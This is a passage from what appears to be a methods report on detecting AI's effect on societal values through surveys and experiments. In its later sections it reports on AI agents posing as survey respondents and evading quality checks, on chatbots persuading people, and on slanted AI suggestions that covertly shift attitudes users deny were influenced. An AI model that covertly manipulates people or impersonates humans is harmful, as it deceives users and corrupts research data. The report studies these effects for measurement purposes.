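One explanation is that each generation cares less about obedience than the one before, and nobody ever changes their mind. The people who were 20 in 2005 were 40 in 2025, and 40% of them chose obedience both times. Another explanation is that the share choosing obedience rises by 10 points for every 20 years people age, but something between 2005 and 2025 lowered it by 10 points at every age. The 20-year-olds of 2005 would then have gained 10 points from aging and lost 10 from whatever happened in that period, which also leaves them at 40%. Only under the second explanation could an event have changed adults' minds.

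A little algebra shows why no amount of data can decide between them. Suppose that each year of age adds *a* points, each calendar year adds *p* and each later year of birth adds *c*. Apart from a constant,

answer = *a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × birth year

Since birth year is the calendar year minus age, this is the same as

answer = (*a* − *c*) × age + (*p* + *c*) × year

A survey can therefore reveal *a* − *c* (0.5 in the table) and *p* + *c* (−0.5), but never the three numbers separately. Adding 1 to *a* and *c* and subtracting 1 from *p* would leave every person's predicted answers unchanged, so neither a bigger sample nor a panel would help.

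Researchers often get round this by assuming that one of the effects, usually age, is zero, and so read every gap between young and old as a difference between generations. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* criticises Welzel for doing this when he reconstructed past scores on his emancipative values index. It reports that he treated the whole of today's age gap as a cohort effect and then added an automatic increase for each passing year. In Bangladesh and Pakistan, among others, the reconstructed series rises while the survey scores fall. The method also shows attitudes in Spain becoming more progressive in the decade after Franco took power. Using such a series as the baseline for measuring AI's effect would build an assumed trend into the baseline.

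Some researchers group neighbouring birth years into one generation, such as 1981 to 1996, and the result can then depend on where they draw the lines. Others treat period and generation effects as random variation around a level, which in effect assumes that they have little trend. It is safer to assume less and accept a range of estimates. In the table, *p* always equals −*a*, so if other evidence suggests that ageing adds between 0 and 0.2 points a year, the period effect lies between 0 and −0.2 points a year, or at most a 4-point fall over the 20 years. Most of the 10-point drop must then come from differences between generations.

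The algebra obscures only the causes of steady trends. If every age group had dropped by 5 points between 2022 and 2026 after decades of stability, no combination of steady ageing effects and steady generational change could have caused the drop.

### Do adults change their minds?

A period effect is possible only to the extent that adults' values can change. Suppose Maria answers yes to a question in 2008 and no in 2010. If she has a settled disposition, one of those answers was a slip or a passing mood. Nobody knows which, so she is equally likely to give either answer in 2012. If she has changed her mind, she will probably say no again.

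Kiley and Vaisey used this idea to choose between the two models described earlier. They took people whom the GSS had interviewed three times over four years, and predicted the third answer from the other two:

third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The number φ is the weight on the more recent of a person's two earlier answers. It is 0.5 when both answers are equally informative, as they would be if people had settled dispositions, and close to 1 when changes last. The number β measures how predictable people are overall.

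For example, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews when asked whether abortion should be legal after rape. If all of them had settled views, about half (129) should have kept the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. The excess suggests lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample. φ was higher for this question than for three-quarters of the others.

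Of the 183 items, 75 showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the rest showed very little. All six questions on gay rights showed lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions and the subject was constantly in the news. Behaviour that other people help to maintain, such as going to church, changed more durably than private opinions. A question on whether children should obey or think for themselves also showed some lasting change, without any obvious public event to explain it. On 22 items the pattern differed by age, and on most of these, people aged 30 or under changed more.

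A year later, the same researchers used a different statistical method and reported even stronger support for settled dispositions (Vaisey and Kiley 2021, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*). The more than 500 questions mentioned in the abstract are the same 183 items counted separately in each of three panels, which makes 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted best in 71% of the cases and lasting change in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The only items that showed lasting change in all three panels were reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar, none of which is a value.

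In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch used six panels from five countries, some of which had followed people for decades, and allowed each person a gradual trend of their own. People changed persistently over their lives, but the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. The model with personal trends fitted 297 of his 428 measures, and the model of settled dispositions fitted 112.

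Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues later tried to reconcile these findings in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. They argue that the two sides disagreed mainly because each counted how many questions showed any change at all, and they point out that people in Lersch's study changed by only about 0.07 SD in ten years. They therefore measured what share of the lasting variation in people's answers came from change during the panel, rather than from differences that people already had when it began. Across 609 items from seven panels, the median share due to change was 9%, and the highest was 26%. Questions on gender roles, civil liberties and religious identity had some of the lowest shares.

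This settles most of the dispute about individuals, but it is less useful for studying averages. If everyone in a panel moved steadily in the same direction by a total of 0.3 SD, or 15 points on a yes/no question near 50%, the value shift would be very large. Yet it would account for only about 1% of the variation in answers, because people's positions relative to one another would not have changed. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge a similar limitation in their test, where α absorbs a shift that affects everyone equally and β absorbs a general narrowing or widening of differences, so neither affects φ. Vaisey and Kiley partly fill this gap by showing that a model in which neither individuals nor averages changed over the four years fit acceptably in 83% of their cases. That is good evidence that Americans' average views moved little between 2006 and 2014, but it cannot rule out a uniform shift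 under some new influence.

### What each view predicts for AI

If dispositions settle early, AI would change a society's values slowly, through the young. Suppose, for illustration, that growing up with chatbots makes people 10 points less likely to value obedience, and that adults who were already over 18 in 2022 are unaffected. If 1.5% of adults are replaced each year, people who grew up with chatbots make up 7.5% of adults after five years, and the share of all adults who value obedience is 0.75 points lower than it would otherwise have been. After 20 years it is 3 points lower. The survey with 1,200 people per wave would need more than 40 years to detect the effect reliably.

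After five years, the same 10-point effect is already complete among people aged 18 to 22. A sample of 1,200 adults includes only about 90 of them, far too few to detect it reliably, but a survey of about 590 people that age in each wave would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers who expect people's values to stay settled once formed should therefore spend the money on extra interviews with young people. They would also need to know how fast young people's values were changing before chatbots, since a 10-point gap between generations could have many causes.

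If adults keep updating, the average could move by several points within a few years, and an ordinary survey would detect the change. The precedent is gay rights, where the public signals all changed at once, and a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people could perhaps have a similar effect. The results on behaviour also suggest that an AI that changes whom people spend time with, or how they work, would have more lasting effects than one that only persuades them through argument.

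Edelmann and colleagues found that, on more than 80% of the GSS items, change accounted for a smaller share of the variation among college graduates than among other people. Graduates probably use chatbots more, so the heaviest users may be the least likely to change. If so, a flat trend among heavy users would be weak evidence that AI has no effect on other people.

Both views allow for temporary swings, which can look large. In *Measuring the Dynamics of Cultural Values and their Role in Human Development*, Ruck (2019) separated two kinds of change in the World and European Values Surveys. Opinion change is fast and dominates in the short run, but it fades, leaving slow, persistent generational change to dominate in the long run. Most of the change that surveys measure in the first few years after ChatGPT's release is therefore likely to be opinion change. An investigator needs at least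 two surveys after a suspected shift, because one cannot show whether the shift lasted.

### How fast values moved before chatbots

Between 1981 and 2022 the WVS questioned 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part at least twice. Their answers show how much values can change without chatbots. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% in the first survey there to 18% in the latest. In Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Even averaged over the full 41 years, these are changes of 0.5 and 0.4 points a year. Some changes were much faster. In Hong Kong the share who thought it important for children to learn responsibility rose from 19% in 2000 to 52% in 2021, or about 1.6 points a year.

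National averages also moved further apart. The differences between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141% between the first wave and the last, and those on the importance of obedience in children grew by 42%. High-income Western countries became more permissive, while many others did not change or became less permissive. An investigator therefore cannot apply one worldwide rate of change to every country. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* compares first and latest scores on the emancipative values index in 29 countries that were not full democracies in 1995. The average rose only from 0.35 to 0.36 over at least fifteen years. Only eight countries moved by 0.05 or more in either direction, and the largest change was Colombia's rise of 0.14. In most of these countries, a jump of 0.05 between two waves would be unusually fast.

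*Cultural Churn* measures the overall change in a country's values. It takes a statistic for the cultural distance between two countries and uses it to compare one country's answers in two successive survey waves. The statistic is zero when the answers are alike. In some countries the shift over several years was as large as the difference between separate nations, while others hardly changed. The index draws on up to 145 WVS questions, so it covers attitudes as well as values.

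| Change in the whole set of answers | Waves 2–3 | Waves 3–4 | Waves 4–5 | Waves 5–6 | Waves 6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| South Korea | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| China | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.016 |

These figures come from the *Supporting Information for Cultural Churn*, which also shows larger shifts in countries going through upheaval. Between waves 2 and 3, in the 1990s, Latvia scored 0.081 and Lithuania 0.073, against 0.011 in Norway. This seems to conflict with the finding, mentioned earlier, that the collapse of communism had no significant effect on people's values in Central and Eastern Europe. The broad index may have picked up changes in attitudes to politics and the economy while deeper priorities stayed the same.

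For the United States, a score above 0.018 between waves 7 and 8 would be the highest on record. Even if nothing had changed, the newest of six scores would have a one-in-six chance of being the highest.

A country's past changes also show how large a new one must be to stand out. Suppose the share choosing obedience changed by +6, −3, +4, −5 and +3 points between successive pre-AI waves (illustrative numbers). The average change is +1, and the changes have an SD of 4.7 points, nearly twice the 2.5 points that sampling error alone would produce. The extra variation comes from real changes in opinion or uncorrected changes in method. Based on these five changes, the next one should fall between about −13 and +15 points 95% of the time. A 7-point rise after ChatGPT's release would therefore be within this country's normal range, even though it would be statistically significant if the investigator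 considered only sampling error.

### Looking for a bend in the trend

A change that continues an old trend is poor evidence for a new cause, so researchers can test for a departure from the trend by fitting a line to surveys from before a chosen date, extending it, and comparing it with later results. AI spread over several years, so its effect is more likely to be a gradual bend than the jump a sudden event should produce.

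The World Values Survey is badly suited to detecting a shift, because even a country that took part in every wave has only seven data points through 2022. The European Social Survey and the General Social Survey are much better because they run more often.

Suppose a country has ten evenly spaced surveys before ChatGPT's release, each with an effective sample of 1,500, and the true trend is a straight line. The extended line becomes less certain over time, so the third survey after the release must differ from it by about 3.4 percentage points to be significant. Comparing two single surveys of the same size gives roughly the same precision but doesn't remove the old trend. The investigator should also repeat the test with false dates, such as 2008 or 2014. If those produce bends just as large, the bend after 2022 is weak evidence of an unusual shift.

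Trends in values also change for reasons other than AI. On the seven WVS questions where countries diverged most, including those on homosexuality and obedience, the divergence slowed after the fifth wave, years before ChatGPT. Growing acceptance of something must also level off as it approaches 100%, and comparing it with a straight-line projection would make the levelling look like an effect of AI. An investigator also has to adjust for recent changes in survey method before testing for a shift, or the test will mostly detect the change in method.

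### Changes in the spread

All of these tests concern averages, so they would miss a narrowing in the spread of answers, like the one in the invented village where ten people rated tradition. Investigators can't detect such a narrowing with a yes/no question, because the spread of its answers depends entirely on their average. They need answers on a scale, such as Schwartz's six-point scale.

The Brown–Forsythe test is a standard way to check whether the spread of answers has changed. For each respondent, the researcher calculates the distance between their answer and the median answer in their wave, then compares the average distance in the two waves. In the village, the median was 3.5 both times, but the average distance from it fell from 1.5 to 0.5. Changes in national surveys would be far smaller. With an effective sample of 800 in each wave and roughly bell-shaped answers, the observed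 SD must change by about 7% to be significant, and the true SD must change by about 10% for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

The spread of answers can narrow for ordinary reasons, such as answers bunching at the end of a scale. A switch from interviews to self-completed forms can also change the spread, because people may choose extreme answers more or less often when they answer alone. Researchers should therefore look at the share choosing each answer as well as the standard deviation. If the standard deviation rises, those shares can show whether the population has split into two camps or scattered more widely. It also helps to measure the spread within each age group and region, since AI could make young people more alike while moving them further from their grandparents.

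Before chatbots, disagreement about values among people in the same country rose in some countries and fell in others, according to WVS data for 1981 to 2022. If AI were making people's values more alike, one would expect this disagreement to shrink in many countries at once, including some where it had been growing.

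## Keeping AI out of the survey

AI can also make survey answers drift or grow more alike while people's values stay the same. Software can pose as a respondent, real respondents can ask a chatbot what to answer, and researchers use language models to interview people, translate questions and sort written answers. Some companies sell polls in which a model supplies all the answers.

### Why machine answers are worse than noise

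Suppose half the people in a country would say yes when asked whether children should learn obedience, while a chatbot would say yes 80% of the time (illustrative numbers). If the chatbot supplies 10% of the answers, the survey reports

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53%

The result is 3 points higher even though no person's views have changed. In general, the error is *c* × (*q* − *p*), where *c* is the chatbot's share of all answers, *q* is how often it says yes and *p* is how often people do.

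Unlike sampling error, this error doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so a larger study makes a false result look more certain. With 1,200 people per wave, a false 3-point rise is not statistically significant. Pooling twenty countries with samples that size would reduce the standard error to roughly half a point and make the same rise highly significant.

A constant error would at least drop out when researchers subtract one wave from another. This one grows as more people use AI.

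| Illustrative numbers | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2027 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's share of answers | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| People who would say yes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Result of the survey | 50% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 53% | 56% |

If some respondents use chatbots to answer the survey, the series would be flat before ChatGPT's release and rise afterwards, just as it would if chatbots were changing people's minds. Other checks also fail to tell the two apart. People who use chatbots most would probably also use them most in surveys, so the apparent shift would be largest among the most exposed. A chatbot that favours obedience in a questionnaire may well favour it in conversation, so the shift would run in the predicted direction. The spread of answers would also narrow. If a fifth of the answers on a six-point scale came from a chatbot that always chose 4, and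 people's own answers averaged 3.5 with an SD of 1.5, the SD would fall by about 10%.

The formula also gives the largest shift that a given share of machine answers can cause. Even a chatbot that always said yes would have to supply 8% of the answers to turn 50% into 54%. An investigator who can show that machines produced no more than 1% of the answers can rule them out as the cause of a shift that large.

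### Fake respondents

In 2025, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, warned of an AI agent that could complete surveys by itself. His abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human. Lin's *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) reports that such agents can now pass nearly all conventional data-quality checks.

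In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping a false identity on a panel for months, because the better platforms track devices and compare people's behaviour across surveys. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, and another used to advise it.

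Estimates of how many survey respondents are AI agents vary widely. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. Their test flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 1% or fewer everywhere else. Even the flagged responses looked more like those of older scripted bots than of chatbots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the test had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people in a trial. But Prolific paid for the study and has not released the test, so outsiders cannot check it.

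*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by contrast, found that between 6% and 41% of online participants failed AI detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Online participants may also fail such tests because they are careless or are getting help from a chatbot, so these rates could overstate the number of agents. Both studies found platforms with few agents, but neither result is a safe guide to the future. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

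Fake respondents can create a false shift in survey results without any AI. In 2025 the Bible Society reported that the share of people in England and Wales who went to church at least monthly had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. The figures came from two YouGov polls of 19,101 and 13,146 adults, according to Christopher Lamb of CNN, and sampling error could not have produced a 4-point rise in samples that large. But YouGov found enough fraudulent respondents in the 2024 data to change the key result by a few points, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. These respondents were concentrated in the groups that the survey had made a special effort to reach, including young people.

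If every fake respondent claimed to go to church, about one fake in every 23 respondents would have been enough to raise the churchgoing figure from 8% to 12%. Questions on rare behaviour or unpopular views are especially vulnerable to fakes who say yes, because the gap between *q* and *p* is wide. A separate survey, British Social Attitudes, which has run since 1983, helped expose the error. NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026) reports that weekly attendance at Christian services in that survey fell from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5% in 2025, with no recent increase among people under 35.

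Pollsters try to screen out fake respondents, but doing so has drawbacks. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three methods on 11,114 American adults who took an opt-in poll, which people volunteer for rather than being chosen at random, in November 2024. The first method used trap questions about things that almost nobody has done. For example, 10% of respondents claimed to have visited the International Space Station. The second used a commercial service to check people's answers and devices before the survey began. The third kept only respondents whose name and address matched a database of registered voters.

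| Screening method | Respondents removed | Yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Problematic written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Commercial prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Match to voter database | 64% | 12% | about 12% |

Matching respondents to the voter database made matters worse because half the sample declined to give a name and address, and those people were mostly genuine. The other two methods improved the data, but they mainly catch people who answer carelessly, which a capable chatbot does not do. When Gordon's team ran three chatbots through their own survey, the chatbots did better than humans on nearly all measures of quality. If 20 of 1,000 respondents are capable chatbots and screening removes 180 careless people, the chatbots' share rises from 2.0% to 2.4%. Adding screening between two waves may also create a false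 shift in the results by removing people who say yes to everything.

Surveys that choose people at random are much harder to flood with fake responses. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who oversees the center's survey methods, calculates that someone with five fake accounts on opt-in platforms could earn $30,000 a month at a dollar a survey. A member of Pew's own panel, recruited by letter from a random list of home addresses, takes fewer than two surveys a month and would earn about $22. This is a good reason to expect little mass fraud on such panels, though it is based on incentives, not a measured fraud rate. Random selection gives less protection against genuine panel members who ask a chatbot when they are unsure what to think about a question.

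### Real people who ask a chatbot

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed participants from a popular research platform, and 34% said they had used a language model to help with questions that ask for a written answer. They also compared human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers generated by models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups in sensitive questions. In a survey of values, answers like these could make a country appear to be growing more tolerant and more united.

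Some individual laboratories report more alarming results. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes studies in which up to 45% of submissions were evidently written by a language model. Some answers included statements that the writer did not experience confusion the way humans do.

The best measurement so far gives a much lower figure. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly. They matched the timing of each conversation to the workers' records of 712,930 submitted studies, from December 2022 to February 2026, and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to a response. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.0% of submissions. Yet 68% of the workers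 had used it for at least one submission, so AI can affect a small share of answers even when most people have used it. People also use AI more for tasks that require a lot of writing than for the average study.

Over half of the assisted submissions contained help with a subjective response, such as an attitude or preference, and over half involved fixed formats, such as ratings and multiple choice, so the problem extends beyond written answers. Workers who used ChatGPT more in daily life were also more likely to use it in studies, and an increase of one SD in daily use roughly doubled the odds. This pattern would make contamination look like an effect of exposure to AI.

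In the obedience example, a rate of 1% would produce an error of only 0.3 points. Sehgal and colleagues also found no increase over more than three years, so the growth in the table above had not happened on Prolific by early 2026. But they could not see whether donors got help from other AI services, which three-quarters of them also used more than once a month. Prolific's workers do surveys for money, so someone who fills in a single long questionnaire at home for a national survey may behave differently.

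It is hard to find out how many survey participants use AI by asking them. In a separate sample of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had used AI to help with a study at least once. Other participants reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, not which ones, and the estimate from this more anonymous method was 14%. But 63% of the sample used ChatGPT weekly. If the workers who donated their histories were typical of weekly users, about 43% of the sample had received such help at least once. Since anonymity made little difference, many people may have forgotten asking a chatbot a quick question or not counted it as help.

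Instructions and detectors don't solve the problem either. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) tested 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk and found that the choice of platform affected AI use more than asking people not to use it. Sehgal and colleagues identified 60 submissions with a payment decision in which a worker had used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban. Researchers had approved and paid for all of them. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that programs for detecting AI text are designed for long passages, not short survey answers. These programs also can't tell whether a person or an AI chose a rating on a scale.

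### Interviewers and translators

An AI interviewer can ask follow-up questions at very little cost. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, describes an experiment with 1,200 participants in which such questions made written answers substantially more specific and detailed. In *AInterviewer* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to chat with a trained human interviewer or an AI and collected 946 responses. Answers to the human interviewers were 38% longer and slightly more specific. The paper treats neither difference as statistically significant, although its p-value for length (0.012) is below the usual 5% threshold. The AI was also a small, early model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

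Length and detail are useful in an interview, but tracking values requires knowing whether human and AI interviewers would record the same share of people who favour obedience. One chatty human interviewer may influence 30 respondents, but other interviewers with different habits partly cancel that out. If one language model conducts every interview, its habits affect all respondents in the same way, and a software update can change those habits overnight. The danger is greatest when the AI can reword questions or invent new ones, because respondents no longer answer the same questionnaire. The chatbot in Rahman and colleagues' experiment shifted people's priorities without recommending anything, and an AI interviewer could do the same just before it records an answer.

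Researchers can test an AI interviewer for bad behaviour before fieldwork starts. For *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), assistants posed as awkward respondents and used a checklist to record what the AI did wrong. Such tests will catch rude or leading questions but are less likely to catch a slight, consistent bias in the answers the AI elicits. To estimate that bias, researchers have to assign some respondents at random to human interviewers.

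Translation can shift answers in one language without affecting the others. Suppose a survey's old translation used a word for obedience that suggests respect for one's grandparents, while a new machine translation uses one that suggests following orders. Fewer parents would then choose obedience. Translating the new version back into English would not reveal the problem, because both words would come back as "obedience". This example is invented, but Rothschild and colleagues warn that AI's errors are most pronounced in languages with little training text and can be hard to detect. Questions in a long series should keep their old translations word for word. For new questions, researchers can randomly give half the sample a human translation and the other half a machine translation, though a small language group may have too few respondents to show a difference.

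### Coding written answers

Written answers are useful for measuring values because people can raise things that the researchers didn't think of. Someone then has to sort the answers into categories, a task called coding. Language models now do this cheaply, but their accuracy depends on the task. Rothschild and colleagues describe a study in which the best of six models came within 1 percentage point of human coders' accuracy in sorting answers about the most important issue facing the country into 50 categories. In another study, on Germans' reasons for taking part in surveys, only a model with extra training for the task performed satisfactorily. Models also classified more Chinese social media posts about the war in Ukraine as neutral than human readers did. In a survey of values, that tendency could make opinion look more moderate than it is.

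For Mercer's study, Pew Research Center had people code 1,200 answers by hand, then revised its instructions to the model until the model and the human coders agreed on 89% of them. That figure may be slightly too high because Pew tested the final instructions on the same answers it had used to improve them. The study estimates that 1% of written answers were probably AI, but nobody had measured the model's accuracy on the "probable AI" category against human coders, because Pew added that category after the hand coding was finished.

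Changing the model can create a shift by itself. Suppose 20% of people, both before and after ChatGPT's release, mention obedience when a survey asks what children should learn.

| Illustrative numbers | Mentions found | False alarms among other answers | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, old model | 90% | 2% | 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 2% = 19.6% |
| Second wave, new model | 95% | 6% | 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 6% = 23.8% |

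Each model codes at least 94% of the answers correctly, but using a different one for each wave produces a false rise of 4 points. The first defence is to recode both waves with the same model. Companies update their online models without notice, so researchers need one they can download and archive, along with its exact instructions and settings. They also need the original answers from the first wave, and keeping these can raise privacy problems. Even then, the archived model may misread newer slang and make more mistakes in later waves.

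Researchers can correct the remaining errors by having people code a random subsample. Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. The idea is to let the model code everything, measure its average error on the answers that people have also coded, and subtract that error from the total:

corrected share = model's share in all answers + (humans' share − model's share in the subsample)

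Suppose the new model finds obedience in 24.2% of 10,000 answers. In a random 500 of them, it finds 119 mentions (23.8%), while human coders find 100 (20%). The corrected share is 24.2 + (20 − 23.8) = 20.4%. With error rates like those in the table, its standard error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 points using the 500 hand-coded answers alone. Matching the corrected estimate's precision by hand would take over 1,200 answers. The better the model predicts what human coders would decide, the fewer answers they need to code for the same precision.

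The correction works whichever way the model is biased, as long as people code a random subsample of answers in every wave and in every group that the researchers want to compare. A correction estimated from Germans in 2025 cannot be used for Turks in 2027. The method also assumes that the human coders are right, so they must follow the same written rules in each wave and should recode some old answers to check that their judgement hasn't drifted. It does nothing about fake respondents or answers taken from a chatbot, because human coders will code those like any others.

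### Synthetic respondents

Instead of surveying people, some firms ask a language model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio would. In one study that Rothschild and colleagues describe, researchers used GPT-3.5 to simulate voters in Germany's 2017 election, and its answers were biased towards the Greens and the Left. Several other studies found that synthetic answers vary less than real ones. Kennedy adds that synthetic answers stereotype groups and represent Republicans less well than Democrats. Models did better when researchers gave them transcripts of long interviews with the people they were imitating, rather than a few facts such as age and party.

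Even a model that answered surveys exactly as today's public does would be useless for detecting a shift in values. It learns about people from text written before its training ended, so its answers can't directly reflect later changes in their values. When a company replaces the model, the answers change even though no people were surveyed. Comparing synthetic polls from 2024 and 2027 would therefore mostly measure differences between the models.

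Researchers can apply the correction for machine coding here too, if they put the same questions to a random sample of real people. But the results then still depend on the real sample, and if the model predicts individuals' answers poorly, the synthetic ones add almost nothing. Synthetic respondents are safer for testing a questionnaire before fieldwork, for example to find a question that sends people to the wrong page.

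### Protecting the fieldwork

The best protection against fake respondents and borrowed answers is an interviewer who visits randomly chosen homes. A real person has to be there to answer, and few people would consult a chatbot in the middle of a conversation. Home visits are expensive, however, and people tend to adapt their answers to an interviewer. Supervised completion reduces that tendency by having respondents answer privately on a tablet while the interviewer stays in the room, but it costs just as much. Interviewers can also invent interviews, so survey teams need to recontact some of the respondents. Neither method keeps AI out of translation or coding. Nor can either show where a respondent's sincere opinions came from, which matters when AI has shaped those opinions, as a later section discusses.

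Many surveys can no longer afford interviewers, and the ESS is about to stop using them. Running interviews and self-completed questionnaires side by side, as in ESS Round 12, is a compromise. SSRS's *How Machine Learning and a Parallel Probability Sample Can Help* proposes a similar check for opt-in polls, using a random sample run alongside them. If chatbots are affecting the self-completed answers, the gap between those and the interview answers should widen over time, and most among heavy users of AI.

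A parallel sample of ordinary size is too small to detect this in one country. In the British part of ESS Round 12, the margin of error is ±0.08 SD, or about ±4 points on a yes/no question near 50%, so it could hide the 3-point error from the obedience example. Round 12 also began in September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, so the gap it measures between interviews and self-completed answers already includes any help from chatbots. Subtracting that gap from later rounds removes contamination only at its 2025 level. If chatbots supplied 2% of self-completed answers in 2025 and 10% in 2029 (illustrative numbers), the correction would remove 0.6 points of the 3-point error and leave 2.4. To catch the rest, the survey would have to interview a smaller random sample in every later round and pay for two sets of fieldwork each time.

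## Estimating AI's effect on individuals by randomised experiment

Suppose a survey with no fake respondents and no change of method finds that people who talk to chatbots every day care less about tradition than people who never do. The chatbots may have changed them, or people who cared little about tradition may have started using chatbots sooner. An experiment can separate these explanations because the researchers choose at random who uses the AI.

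### What random assignment settles

If chance alone decides who gets the AI, the people who get it and the people who don't will be alike on average in age, schooling, religion and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. The people who don't get it, called the control group, therefore show roughly what the others would have been like without the AI. If the two groups' values later differ by more than chance would produce, the AI caused the difference.

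Luck matters less in larger experiments. If researchers split N people evenly and question them before and after, the standard error of the estimated effect, in SDs, is about

2 / √N × √(1 − r²)

where *r* is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. With 200 people and a correlation of 0.8 (illustrative numbers), the standard error is 0.085 SD, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.17 SD. Without the earlier answers, the margin would be ±0.28 SD.

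Researchers running a randomised experiment must still choose what to compare the AI with. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people talked to a chatbot that argued about the minimum wage, immigration or transgender rights, some watched a video of a person giving their position on the same topic, and others watched an unrelated video. Comparing the chatbot with the unrelated video shows how persuasive the chatbot is. Comparing it with the human video shows what would change if chatbots replaced the persuasion people already encounter, which is closer to the counterfactual needed to estimate AI's effect on a whole society.

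Experiments like this treat people one at a time, so they also miss spillovers, which a later section covers.

### One persuasive conversation

Most experiments on AI and opinion use a single conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had nearly 77,000 participants. Most of them rated their agreement with a political statement, chatted with a language model instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and other participants read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI. The conversations changed opinions more than the written messages did.

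*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used a stricter control, a chat with ChatGPT about a non-political topic, so that the effect of enjoying a conversation would not be counted as persuasion. Compared with that control, AI moved people's agreement with British policies by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, elite competitive debaters by 8, and randomly chosen members of the public by 5.

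The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Factual argument also mattered in *Just the Facts* (2026), where AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Of the changes to the chatbot's instructions, only telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument clearly weakened the effect.

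These findings may not carry over well to values. Learning a fact about wages can change a person's view of the minimum wage, but few facts bear directly on whether obedience matters. Well-established loyalties also seem harder to move than views on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

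An AI can also influence people without openly arguing. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes experiments in which a writing assistant offered slanted suggestions. People's attitudes moved towards the slant, though most called the assistant reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced them. In another experiment, reported in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, about half of the people who talked to a biased model noticed the bias, but it influenced them as much as those who didn't notice. Asking people whether a chatbot has changed their views is therefore a poor way to find out.

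The evidence on warnings is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. A stronger warning did reduce persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 British adults. That warning showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Everyday users seldom see anything like that, so an experiment that reveals the chatbot's purpose may underestimate the effect of a hidden one.

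### Values and moral standards

There is now a lot of evidence on attitudes. The UK's AI Security Institute alone has run dozens of studies of AI's influence, with more than 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). The three papers discussed next, which come closest to measuring values, had 651 participants in total.

Only Rahman and colleagues used Schwartz's questionnaire. They found that chatbots briefly shifted people's priorities towards personal goals. Their 200 American participants each advised strangers on three real dilemmas, about a job offer, a family quarrel over a career, and moving out of a struggling household. After each dilemma, they rated a different set of 19 of Schwartz's portraits. Before advising on the second dilemma, three-quarters of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini,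 and the rest read a fixed text about it written by an AI.

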